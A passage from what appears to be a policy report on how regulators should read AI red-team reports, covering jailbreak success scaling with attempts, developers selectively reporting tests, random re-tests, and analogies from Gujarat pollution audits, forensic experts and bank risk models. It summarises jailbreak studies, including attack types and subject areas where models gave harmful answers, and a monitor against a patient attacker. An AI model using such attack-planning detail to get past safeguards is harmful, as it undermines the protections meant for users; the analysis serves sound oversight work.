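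This explanation also shows that the formula fails unless there are enough very hard targets, distributed in a particular mathematical pattern. The prompts tested on Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, didn't meet that condition. Attackers broke through on every prompt within their budget, and the success rate rose faster than the formula predicts.

The formula is also unreliable for small budgets, so a regulator shouldn't use it to estimate what a very short test would have found. In the invented case, it would give a success rate of 0.05% at ten attempts. But 100 independent attempts are ten sets of ten, so the rate at ten must be at least a tenth of the 5% rate at 100, or 0.5%.

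Schaeffer and colleagues found that they could estimate *b* more accurately, or with far fewer attempts, by looking at how often attacks on each target succeeded instead of fitting a curve to the averages. A regulator could therefore learn a lot by asking for the number of successes on each target, which the developer can provide with very little work if it kept its logs. But a regulator can't estimate *a* or *b* from a report with no successes. It may learn more about future attacks from a long test that broke 5% of targets than from a short test that broke none.

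### How far a clean report should change a regulator's mind

The rule of three gives an upper limit on a failure rate, but a regulator's decision about whether the product is safe enough to approve also depends on what the regulator believed before reading the report. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later decisions, and recommends stating prior knowledge candidly instead. For example, a regulator that used the bounds as estimates would rate an assistant with 100 clean tests as ten times as dangerous as one with 1,000, even if they were the same product.

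Suppose half of 200 products are safe, and each goes through one test that the developer and regulator agreed on in advance. A safe product passes 95% of the time and an unsafe one 20% of the time, so the test produces 95 clean reports from safe products and 20 from unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, one clean report raises the probability that a product is safe from 50% to about 83% (95 out of 115).

Now suppose that each developer secretly runs five independent tests and shows the regulator the best. Almost every safe product gets at least one clean result. An unsafe product fails all five with probability 0.8^5, or 33%, so it gets at least one clean result 67% of the time. The regulator now receives about 100 clean reports from safe products and 67 from unsafe ones. Each report has the same wording and lists the same number of attempts as before, but the probability that the product is safe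 is only about 60%. With ten secret tests, it would be 53%, hardly better than with no report.

If the developer had reported all five tests, five clean results would have raised the probability of safety above 99.9%, and only one clean result would have reduced it almost to zero. In practice, both effects would be smaller because tests by the same team would share many attacks and wouldn't be fully independent.

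A developer can get much the same advantage from one short test. Suppose the agreed test lasts four weeks, the period the EU's Code of Practice suggests, and the chance of surviving each week stays constant. The table shows what a clean report would be worth at other lengths, again starting from 50%.

| Length of attack | Safe products that pass | Unsafe products that pass | Probability that a product with a clean report is safe |
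|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 99% | 67% | 60% |
| 2 weeks | 97% | 45% | 69% |
| 4 weeks | 95% | 20% | 83% |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 4% | 96% |

A clean report from one week of attacks supports a probability of about 60%, the same as the best of five secret four-week tests. The one-week test costs less, and the developer doesn't have to hide anything.

These results depend on the starting point. If the regulator had thought that only 20% of products were safe, a clean report from the four-week test would raise the figure to 54%. If the regulator had started at 80%, the report would raise it to 95%. The results also depend on the pass rates, which someone has to measure, for example by running the same attacks on a product known to be unsafe, such as an old version with a documented flaw. If the attacks break it in eight trials out of ten, 20% is a reasonable estimate of the pass rate for unsafe products.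 Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how well their attacks worked on them.

How certain the regulator needs to be depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If approving an unsafe product would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the regulator should want odds of at least 100 to 1 that the product is safe before approving it. One clean four-week test raises even odds to 4.75 to 1. Three clean, independent tests would raise them to about 107 to 1, though 14% of safe products would fail at least one.

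The number of clean prompts needed soon becomes impractical as failures get rarer. Kaur calculates how many it would take to produce the same hundredfold change in the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. Distinguishing 1% from 0.5% takes 915 prompts, while distinguishing 0.01% from 0.005% takes 92,097.

### When silence should count against a developer

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published the classic argument that sellers who control the evidence about their products will disclose even bad results. Suppose an independent laboratory scores every product from 0 to 100, developers can't forge the scores, and all scores are equally common. If a developer stays silent, the regulator might first assume an average score of 50. But then every developer with a score above 50 would publish it, and the average unpublished score would fall to 25. Developers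 with scores above 25 would then publish too, and so on until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain from publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and it means that the regulator should treat silence as the worst possible result.

The argument works only if the regulator knows that the developer has a result. If half the developers never ran the test, a silent developer may have nothing to hide, and the regulator can't assume the worst. The process then stops at a score of about 41. Developers with better scores publish them, while those with worse scores keep quiet and benefit from the doubt. Even if 90% of developers ran the test, the process would stop at about 24. A legal duty to test therefore makes silence more informative, because it removes the innocent explanation that the developer never ran the test.

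Unravelling also fails when developers can disclose something without disclosing what matters. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) lists ways sellers do this, such as choosing which results to publish, delaying or burying bad ones, and making the information so complex that buyers miss the important part. According to the paper, AI suppliers can publicise good benchmark results and say little about safety risks. Similarly, when nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier food products tended to use them, while makers of unhealthy ones often didn't.

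In nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one measure reported with exact numbers of both harmful results and trials. A regulator that followed Grossman and Milgrom would assume each missing number was unfavourable. That would be harsh on a developer that forgot to report a number, but the developer could quickly supply it.

### Designing a test to persuade

Even a developer that reports every result can still choose a test that suits it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible and may choose what to investigate, but must report the full outcome honestly.

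If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor gets more convictions with a less precise investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it implicates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. Each implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows the prosecutor designed the investigation to get more convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

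This investigation doesn't make the judge right more often. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right 70 times out of 100. With it, the judge correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40, which is also 70.

An AI developer can do something similar by choosing the length of the attack. Suppose that only 30% of products are safe, the regulator approves any product that is at least 50% likely to be safe, and the pass rates follow the table above. A clean report after ten working days would raise the probability that the product is safe to only 48%, while one after 11 days would raise it to just over 50%. A developer that doesn't know whether its product is safe would therefore choose an 11-day test, which would give it a 58% chance of a clean report and approval. A 20-day test would give it only a 43% chance. The developer would be following the rules and could disclose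 the exact length of its test.

The regulator can respond by demanding more certainty. If the judge required 80% certainty instead of 50%, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate only about one innocent defendant in nine. Convictions would fall from 60 to 37.5 per 100 defendants, and wrongful convictions from 30 to 7.5. The prosecutor would choose a better investigation because a worse one would no longer persuade the judge. Similarly, a regulator that approves anything slightly more likely safe than not gives developers a reason to design tests that only just reach that level.

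### Deciding when to stop

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the prosecutor fixes the whole investigation in advance, but companies usually learn as they go and decide each week whether to continue. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a sponsor, such as a drug company, that pays for research and always wants approval. The results are public and raise or lower everyone's belief in the product. The sponsor stops when that belief is just high enough for approval, or gives up when it falls so low that more research isn't worth the cost.

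Suppose the belief that a product is safe starts at 30% and the regulator approves at 50%. If research is free and the sponsor is patient, the sponsor keeps testing as long as approval is still possible, and the belief reaches 50% for 60 products out of 100. This matches the prosecutor's result, even though this sponsor only chose when to stop. If research is expensive and the sponsor gives up when the belief falls to 10%, 50 products reach approval and the sponsor abandons the other 50, five of which are safe.

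Henry and Ottaviani compare three ways of dividing the power to decide. In the first, the sponsor makes one request and the regulator must accept or reject it on the evidence available, so the sponsor does only the research needed for approval. In the second, the regulator can keep asking for more research. It sets a higher standard because it doesn't pay for the research, and this leads sponsors to give up earlier. In the third, the regulator commits to a standard before research starts. Its best choice is somewhat more lenient than the standard it would otherwise insist on, so that sponsors keep investigating. Both sides are then better off than when the regulator can keep asking for more.

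If research is free and delay does no harm, a standard fixed in advance also works better than letting the sponsor decide when to stop, because the sponsor would get too many harmful products approved. But once research is expensive enough or delay does enough harm, the ranking largely reverses. Regulators then tend to demand too much, and sponsors drop good products that a little more research would have vindicated.

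That is a serious argument against making every test longer, but it probably applies less to AI developers than to drug companies. In the model, the public benefit includes the sponsor's profits, which a safety regulator may reasonably give less weight. Everyone in the model also sees the results as they arrive. An AI developer can watch a test fail in private and start another, so a regulator that leaves the decision to the developer may not get even the limited honesty that Henry and Ottaviani assume.

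### When picking the best result can help

Under some conditions, a regulator benefits when a developer shows only its best result. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares a random result with the best of several, assuming that the evaluator knows how many results there were.

Suppose each test score equals the product's true safety plus luck, and the luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points. A single score is often ten points off in either direction. The best of five scores is about 12 points too high on average, but its error varies less, with a standard deviation of about seven points. A regulator that knows a score is the best of five can subtract 12 and get a more accurate estimate than a single random score would give.

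The opposite happens when luck follows an exponential distribution, in which very large positive errors are more common. The best of five results then has a standard deviation of about 12 points instead of ten, and selection makes the regulator's decision worse. The best results cluster together when huge lucky scores are rare, but spread out when those scores are fairly common, because the best result may be one of them.

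Clean reports usually belong to the harmful case because a pass doesn't show by how much the product passed. An earlier paper, *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017), studies a researcher who secretly runs two experiments with coarse results and reports the better one. Such selection hurts an evaluator who needs strong evidence to approve, like the regulator facing five secret tests. It can help an evaluator who approves unless the evidence is very bad, because if even the better result is poor, the product is almost certainly poor.

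A regulator could reduce the harm from selection by asking for a detailed score, such as how many attempts each target survived, but it would still need to know how many tests the developer ran. Di Tillio and colleagues find that uncertainty about this number tends to hurt the evaluator. In the earlier example, suppose the regulator thinks that half of developers run one test and half run five. A clean report then supports a probability of 69%, whichever kind of developer sent it. An honest developer that ran one test loses 14 percentage points of credibility because the regulator can't tell it apart from those that ran five.

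Developers can also lose from their freedom to select results. If the regulator expects them to report their best result, it raises its standard, and they have to run extra tests to meet it. Di Tillio and colleagues call the worst case a credibility crisis, in which both sides would be better off if strict procedures made selection impossible. An honest AI developer therefore has a selfish reason to support such procedures.

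All these models assume that evaluators adjust correctly for selection, which real people may not do. *Persuasion Bias in Science: An Experiment on Strategic Sample Selection* tested the theory in a laboratory. Participants playing the researcher selected results much as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly, and the researcher always gained from being able to manipulate. A regulator probably shouldn't rely on its reviewers' unaided judgment to discount a report by the right amount.

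### Remedies and what they cost

Advance registration deals directly with secret tests. Before the test begins, the developer tells the regulator which version it will attack, what counts as success, its attack budget and when the test will stop. It must then report the result, whatever it is. In the running example, this raises the value of a clean report from 60% back to 83%.

Registration can still allow developers to test privately beforehand. If a developer runs five private tests and then registers one with new attacks, an unsafe product still has only a 20% chance of passing the registered test. The registered test loses its value only if the developer has already practised on the same attacks, so somebody else should choose them or keep them secret.

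Registering a test plan takes little effort, but a fixed plan can weaken the attack. Skilled attackers change direction when something looks promising, and a plan that listed every prompt would prevent that. The register should therefore fix the targets, budget and stopping rule, and leave the attackers free to choose their methods. It should also stay confidential until the test is over, because criminals and competitors could use it. Registration may also lead developers to run fewer tests. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator may sometimes prefer to tolerate selection, because the chance to pick a good result encourages the researcher to collect more evidence.

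If the regulator sets the budget, the developer can't choose to stop testing at 11 days on the grounds that this is just enough. The regulator could also require more effort for products that could do more harm.

However, harder tests also fail more safe products. In the table above, the eight-week test fails 10% of them and the four-week test fails 5%. Beyond some point, extra severity stops helping. If an attack breaks 90% of unsafe products and 85% of safe ones, a clean report again supports only a 60% probability that the product is safe, and most safe products never reach the market. Henry and Ottaviani's model suggests that the regulator should announce its standard early and not raise it later, since developers who expect it to keep rising may give up on products worth saving.

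Random re-tests give the regulator evidence that the developer didn't choose. Environmental regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat used such checks in a trial with factory auditors. Suppose an AI regulator receives 100 clean reports a year and repeats the four-week test on a random one in ten of those products, using new attacks. If each re-test takes four people one month, the regulator needs 40 person-months of skilled labour a year, plus access to the products.

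A failed re-test doesn't prove that a developer cheated. Even if every developer ran exactly one honest test, about 18% of products with clean reports would fail a second one, and most of those would be unsafe products that had passed the first by luck. If every developer secretly ran five tests, about 35% would fail. After a few dozen re-tests, a regulator could start to see whether clean reports in general were as reliable as they should be.

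Re-tests after approval also address Singh's patient attacker, as long as the attacker can't tell when they are happening. Singh tried continuous monitoring that permanently withdrew approval after too many violations. This reduced security violations from 12 to about four per 24 assigned tasks, even when the attacker could see how the monitoring worked. The system also completed fewer tasks because the monitor shut it down, and an insurer would have to weigh that against the files the monitor saved.

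Penalties give developers a reason to comply with the other remedies. Suppose a developer gains €10 million by hiding failed tests of an unsafe product. If the regulator re-tests one product in ten, and a re-test has an 80% chance of exposing the problem, the developer has an 8% chance of being caught. A fine would have to exceed €125 million to make hiding unprofitable. If the regulator re-tested half of all products, the chance would rise to 40%, and a fine above €25 million would be enough. Large fines can replace some expensive re-tests, but only for companies that could afford to pay them, and only if investigators can find the hidden runs in the developer's logs.

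Regulators should penalize developers for hiding a test or falsifying its record. If regulators also punished developers for finding failures, developers could most easily avoid fines by attacking their own products less. Regulators would then receive more clean reports, but each would be weaker evidence that a product withstands attack.

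## Experiments on who hires the tester and how long the attack runs

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has tried random re-tests together with three other changes to the way factories hire and pay auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The trial assigned factories to the new system at random, so it provides unusually strong evidence about what happens when a company can no longer choose who checks it.

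### The Gujarat audit trial

A 1996 court order requires Gujarat's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Normally, the factory chose and paid the auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and report to both the factory and the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams needed qualified engineers and scientists, a firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify an auditor that filed false reports.

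Factories said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use for enforcement and mostly gave them only a formal review.

The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the new system had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.

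Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges weren't allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing with the auditors for clients. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy, as measured by these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

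Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know their work might be checked. Those auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limits, while the colleges found that only 56% were. The auditors also favoured figures just below the limit, which were less likely to attract attention. For dust and soot from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. Only 19% of the colleges' readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit.

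The new system led auditors to falsely report about 80% fewer readings as within the limits, with the share falling from 29 percentage points to about five. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations at plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the drop.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The improvement was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group raise the estimate, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

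The share of readings within the limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the pollution cuts and many remained over the limit. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. An AI regulator that gets more honest test reports but rarely acts on them shouldn't expect developers to make their products much safer.

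Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system costs $1,300 per plant and brings $7,300 in benefits, though the benefit figure depends on rough estimates of the harm from pollution. Their funders included the US National Science Foundation, the International Growth Centre and the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation.

### Which part of the package worked

The trial can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them, and there were too few plants to test each one separately. There is weaker evidence about two of them. When accuracy pay began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. That suggests the bonus helped, but it wasn't randomised, so something else that changed at the start of that year could be responsible. Auditors also became more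 accurate at plants in the old system after a college had recently checked one of their clients, which suggests they feared being caught.

The changes probably also depend on one another. If a regulator raised auditors' pay without checking their work, auditors could pocket the extra money. If it added back-checks but let factories keep choosing their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win clients. If it assigned auditors at random but left the fee below the cost of measuring, auditors would still have a reason to skip measurements.

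Under an EU rule, the Commission assigns a notified body to a few AI systems, but the developer still pays that body, and the rule doesn't include random re-tests or accuracy-based pay. The Gujarat trial doesn't show that assignment alone would produce an improvement close to 80%.

Italy's experience is more informative about assignment. Italian mayors used to appoint the auditors of their towns' budgets, but in 2011 Italy began drawing auditors at random from a pool of experts instead. Towns switched at different times, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that hadn't. This comparison is weaker evidence than a trial because towns that switched early may have differed in other ways.

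Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, largely because they could raise more tax. The improvement was larger where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors. It was also larger where the new auditors had more expertise, so a random draw from a poorly qualified pool might achieve little.

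Barone, Conti and colleagues, in *Auditors conflict of interest*, studied the same reform and found that towns' reported finances got worse, mainly in places with less trust and civic participation. In those places, some statistical signs of manipulated accounts also became less common. Their result could mean that the new auditors exposed problems the old ones had hidden, whereas Vannutelli's suggests that mayors fixed such problems. Both are plausible effects of stricter auditing. But the studies disagree about whether surpluses rose or fell, so the benefits of random assignment alone are less certain than those of the whole Gujarat package.

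### Experts who lean towards the side that hired them

Some of Gujarat's auditors apparently invented readings. A tester can also favour a client without being dishonest. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2013) found this among psychologists and psychiatrists who assess offenders for courts. The researchers offered 118 of these experts a two-day workshop on standard tests for assessing sexual offenders if they would do some paid work afterwards, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

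Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that 108 of the experts returned a few weeks later and each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. The lawyer claimed to represent the prosecution when speaking to half of them and the defence when speaking to the rest. Each expert then scored up to four offenders from case files and was paid $100 a file. There was actually no legal case, everyone had the same main files, and only four experts guessed that they were in an experiment.

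Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave scores on a psychopathy checklist that were about three points higher on average than those from experts who thought they were working for the defence. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, this means the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of defence experts.

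The researchers also compared every possible pair of opposing experts. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher than the defense expert's, a gap that ordinary disagreement would produce less than 3% of the time. Courts often treat a score of 30 or more as a warning sign, so a six-point difference can determine whether a score reaches that threshold.

Both sides paid the experts the same fee regardless of the score. OpenAI likewise says that payment to its outside assessors never depends on their results, which removes one reason to be lenient but probably not the tendency to favor whoever hired them. Some experts may have hoped for more work from the same lawyer, and the experiment can't separate that motive from loyalty.

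The experts also scored offenders on a second test that left less to their judgement, and the two sides differed less on it. This suggests that AI testers would have less room for bias if the regulator defined a successful attack beforehand. For the insurer's email assistant, "the reply contained another customer's policy number" leaves less to judgement than "the reply revealed sensitive information".

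The experts were poor judges of their own bias. When the researchers asked who was most vulnerable to it, those in public service tended to name private practitioners, and older and younger experts named each other. An AI tester's signed statement that it feels impartial is therefore weak evidence that it is.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany the same ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. They told the participants that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them.

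Participants working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20 out of 100 on average, compared with about 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer. The differences across the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance, but the evidence participants found most convincing leaned slightly towards their own side.

This was a weaker test than the American one. More than half of the participants were students, and they received small vouchers or course credit instead of a professional fee. The researchers also fell short of their goal of at least 206 participants, so they could easily have missed a modest effect. Otzipka and Volbert cite two earlier sets of experiments that used the same hiring letters. Sauerland and colleagues found the bias, but Arbiyah and colleagues didn't. Field studies of court cases do show experts' conclusions varying with the side that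 hired them.

Otzipka and Volbert also asked half of their participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this made no significant difference. Asking people in the earlier experiments to consider both sides or other possible explanations also did little or nothing. Telling AI testers to keep an open mind is therefore a poor substitute for changing who hires them.

In practice, experts also choose their clients. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) surveyed 206 American forensic psychologists about death penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not for the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. AI testers who distrust a developer might also turn down its contracts, so it would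 choose from a friendlier group. An experiment that assigns clients at random, as Murrie's did, leaves out this source of bias.

### Giving the attacker more attempts

The effect of attack effort is easier to study than the effect of who hires the tester, because researchers can attack the same AI model again with more effort. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of open models, ranging from under ten million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on simple tasks such as deciding whether an email is spam. The success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power for the attack, even against models trained to resist it.

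Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. If both sides doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. This advantage shrank as the models got larger, so defence might eventually win if the trend continues. The models were modest by 2026 standards, but the smooth rise in attack success means that a test at a single compute budget cannot show how quickly attacks improve with more computing power.

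Schaeffer and colleagues based the formula relating success to the number of attempts partly on data that Hughes and colleagues published in 2024. The data came from attacks on versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, and Schaeffer and colleagues used the results for 159 harmful requests. The formula is a power law, so its exponent, *b*, stays the same however many attempts the attacker makes.

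In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli, at the University of Chicago, argued that the exponent isn't constant. He attacked five open models with three to nine billion parameters, using 400 harmful requests for some of them and up to 10,000 attempts per request. The exponent rose with the number of attempts, so the hardest targets fall sooner than a power law fitted to a short test would predict.

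A power law and Biroli's formula can give very different predictions for long attacks. With the values Biroli estimated for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an attacker would succeed on about 23% of requests within ten attempts and 63% within 100. A power law drawn through those two points predicts that the attacker would still have failed on 4.5% of requests after 10,000 attempts, while Biroli's formula predicts 0.4%. Out of 400 requests, that is 18 compared with about two. A developer that used the power law would make its product look more resistant than it was.

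Predicting the result of a long test with Biroli's method still takes more outputs than running the test. For each request, the method used 30,000 outputs (300 for each of 100 variations) to predict what would happen with 10,000 variations tried once each. It also didn't adjust its attempts after earlier failures, as a skilled attacker would.

Biroli also attributes the slow rise in success to a mixture of easy and hard targets, but with fewer extremely hard ones than a power law requires. A regulator could avoid relying on either formula by asking for success rates measured after, for example, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, and being wary of predictions for far more attempts than were tested.

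### When most successes come early

Another study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), seems to suggest that long attacks are hardly worth the effort. It extended the June red-team study of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 to the newer Fable 5.1. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence ran the tests with software it developed, so it has some interest in showing that the software finds weaknesses. Five AI judges from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least four had to agree.

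In the strongest attack, software searched for a way past the model's safeguards in up to three steps. The first step produced 52% of the successes against Fable 5 and 54% of those against Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that extra steps bring diminishing returns.

That is compatible with Biroli's results. In the Qwen example, the first ten attempts break 23% of the targets, or about 2.3 percentage points per attempt. The next 90 add 40 points, or 0.44 per attempt. The remaining 9,900 add another 36 points, or only 0.004 per attempt. A tester who stopped after 100 attempts because new ones rarely worked would miss more than a third of the failures.

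A three-step test can't show whether success would level off or keep rising slowly over thousands of attempts. A criminal who wants one particular customer's file and can automate the attack may find the later attempts well worth making.

### More attempts or more kinds of attack

Franco's figures also depend heavily on the type of attack. Each attempt is a single prompt in the first two rows of the table and a series of prompts aimed at one harmful request in the last two.

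| Type of attack | Attempts on each model | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguise | 46,956 | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One persuasive prompt | 7,826 | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision | 4,346 (Opus 4.8); 3,766 (Fable 5) | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Branching search | 7,826 | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A large number of attempts doesn't make up for a weak attack. Against Opus 4.8, nearly 47,000 attempts with fixed disguises produced 80 confirmed successes, while persuasive prompts produced 235 with a sixth as many attempts.

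Testing with one strong attack isn't enough either. Fable 5.1 looks about as resistant as Opus 4.8 under branching search, but persuasion succeeds against Fable 5.1 more than twice as often as against Opus 4.8, and about 18 times as often as against Fable 5. Part of the gap between the two Fable models may exist because Franco used a newer AI model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the subject of the request. Across the two types of attack that all three models faced, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, giving harmful answers to 26.7% of attempts, while both Fable models were at or near zero. A developer could therefore considerably lower the overall attack success rate it reports by choosing which subjects to include.

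Splitting a fixed number of attempts across several types of attack can make a developer more likely to find a weakness. Suppose the developer of the insurer's assistant has 100 attempts to get one customer's file. Only one of five types of attack can work, the developer doesn't know which, and each attempt of that type succeeds 5% of the time. If the developer picks one type at random and uses it 100 times, it has about a 20% chance of finding the weakness. If it uses each type 20 times, the chance rises to about 64%.

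The advantage shrinks when successes are rarer. If each attempt of the right type succeeds only 1% of the time, the chances are about 13% and 18%. Variety also takes more work than the calculation assumes, because a specialist may need days to develop a new type of attack but can repeat an old one with almost no effort.

A sensible test would probably start with a moderate number of attempts at each of several types of attack, then spend most of the remaining budget on whichever type came closest to working. It needs many attempts of at least one type so that a regulator can see how the success rate grows with more attempts. Some repetition can also be efficient, since Biroli found that running the same variation of a request more than once could make better use of computing power than always trying a new one.

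### From factories and courtrooms to AI testing

Because assignment was random, we can conclude that the Gujarat package caused the more honest reports, and that the American experts' scores differed because of which client they believed they were working for. None of these experiments randomly assigned AI evaluators to developers, so how well the results apply to AI depends on how closely AI evaluation resembles the situations they studied.

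A factory's wastewater has a true pollution level, so two competent auditors who sample the same pipe on the same day should get similar readings, but competent red teams may find different weaknesses in the same model.

This makes Gujarat's accuracy bonus hard to copy. Paying AI testers for matching a second team's findings would give them a reason to stick to well-known attacks, while paying them for each failure found would give them a reason to exaggerate minor ones. A regulator could instead include an old model with documented flaws among the products and pay testers according to how many of those flaws they found, as long as they couldn't recognise the model.

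The original problem was also cruder in Gujarat, where the usual fee didn't cover the cost of the measurements. An AI testing firm with skilled staff and a reputation to protect is less likely to invent results, so a reform may have less dishonesty to remove. Subtler bias, like that of the court experts, seems more likely.

The American experiment compared two opposing sides and had no neutral group, so it can't show how far an expert hired by one side departs from what a neutral one would say. Otzipka and Volbert did include experts hired by the court, whose ratings and choice of evidence didn't differ significantly from those of either side's experts. An AI developer's tester usually has no opponent, so the three-point gap on the psychopathy checklist isn't a good estimate of how lenient that tester would be.

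Random assignment also helps less when the tester depends on the developer for access. Gujarat's auditors could take their own samples once they were inside the factory. A randomly assigned AI evaluator could still be given a slow connection, an unrepresentative version of the model or too little computing power. The regulator would have to set the evaluator's access and attack budget as well as choose the evaluator.

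There are too few developers of the most advanced AI for a trial as large as Gujarat's. But there may eventually be enough developers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to compare evaluators that developers choose with evaluators that a regulator assigns.

Until then, a regulator could adapt the courtroom experiment. It could recruit about 100 professional red-teamers, give them all the same model with known flaws and the same number of days, and tell half that the developer had hired them and half that the regulator had. Comparing how many flaws each group found would show whether the client affected their effort as well as their scoring. The researchers would have to mislead the participants, which may work only once in such a small profession. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that forensic experts would probably never believe his team again.

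## What records and failures in banking and medical devices show

Researchers can also study biased testing without misleading anyone, because banks file risk estimates with their supervisors, and these can be compared with later losses. Economists have used these filings to study whether banks report less risk when they have more to gain from it. Honest error is hard to rule out, since a bank whose estimate turns out too low may have lowered it deliberately or just been wrong.

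### German banks and their default estimates

In 2007 Germany adopted international rules, known as Basel II, that let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against a loan. The main input is the bank's estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate means less capital. Under the older standard approach, the requirement for an ordinary company loan doesn't depend on the bank's estimate.

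Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used central bank records on 1,603 banks. Only 45 applied to use models to set their capital requirements, but these were the largest banks and made about half the loans. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years each of the 45 banks had some loans under the model rules and others under the standard approach. The banks estimated default probabilities for both groups of loans, but the estimates affected capital requirements only for loans under the model rules.

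Behn and colleagues found that banks' estimates of default probability for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements. Suppose a toolmaker borrows from two of these banks, one that has moved its loan to the model rules and one still waiting for approval. If the waiting bank puts the probability at 1%, the results imply that the other would typically put it at 0.71% to 0.78%. Both banks are estimating the same thing, because German loan contracts usually treat a default on one loan as a default on all of them.

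This comparison rules out several innocent explanations. An unexpected recession, or a toolmaker that hid its problems, would have misled both banks. The gap also remained after the researchers allowed for differences between banks in each year, so it didn't arise just because some banks were more optimistic than others. The approved models were also no worse than the others and, if anything, were slightly better at telling which borrowers would default.

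Between 2008 and 2012, banks reported an average default probability of 1.8% for loans under the model rules, but 2.1 to 3.0% of those borrowers defaulted each year. For loans still under the standard approach, the average estimate was 2.6%, and 1.9 to 2.6% of borrowers defaulted each year. Banks also charged more interest on the model-based loans, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9%, which suggests that they knew the loans were risky. But the interest figures cover a much smaller set of loans, and a bank may charge a high rate for other reasons, such as a lack of competition.

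Under the Basel formula, cutting a low estimate of default probability lowers required capital more than cutting a high one by the same amount. A bank trying to save capital would therefore understate the risk of its safest borrowers most, and the researchers found this pattern. The table groups the model-based loans by the default probability that banks reported.

| Reported probability of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured lending, using reported figures | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
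|---|---|---|---|
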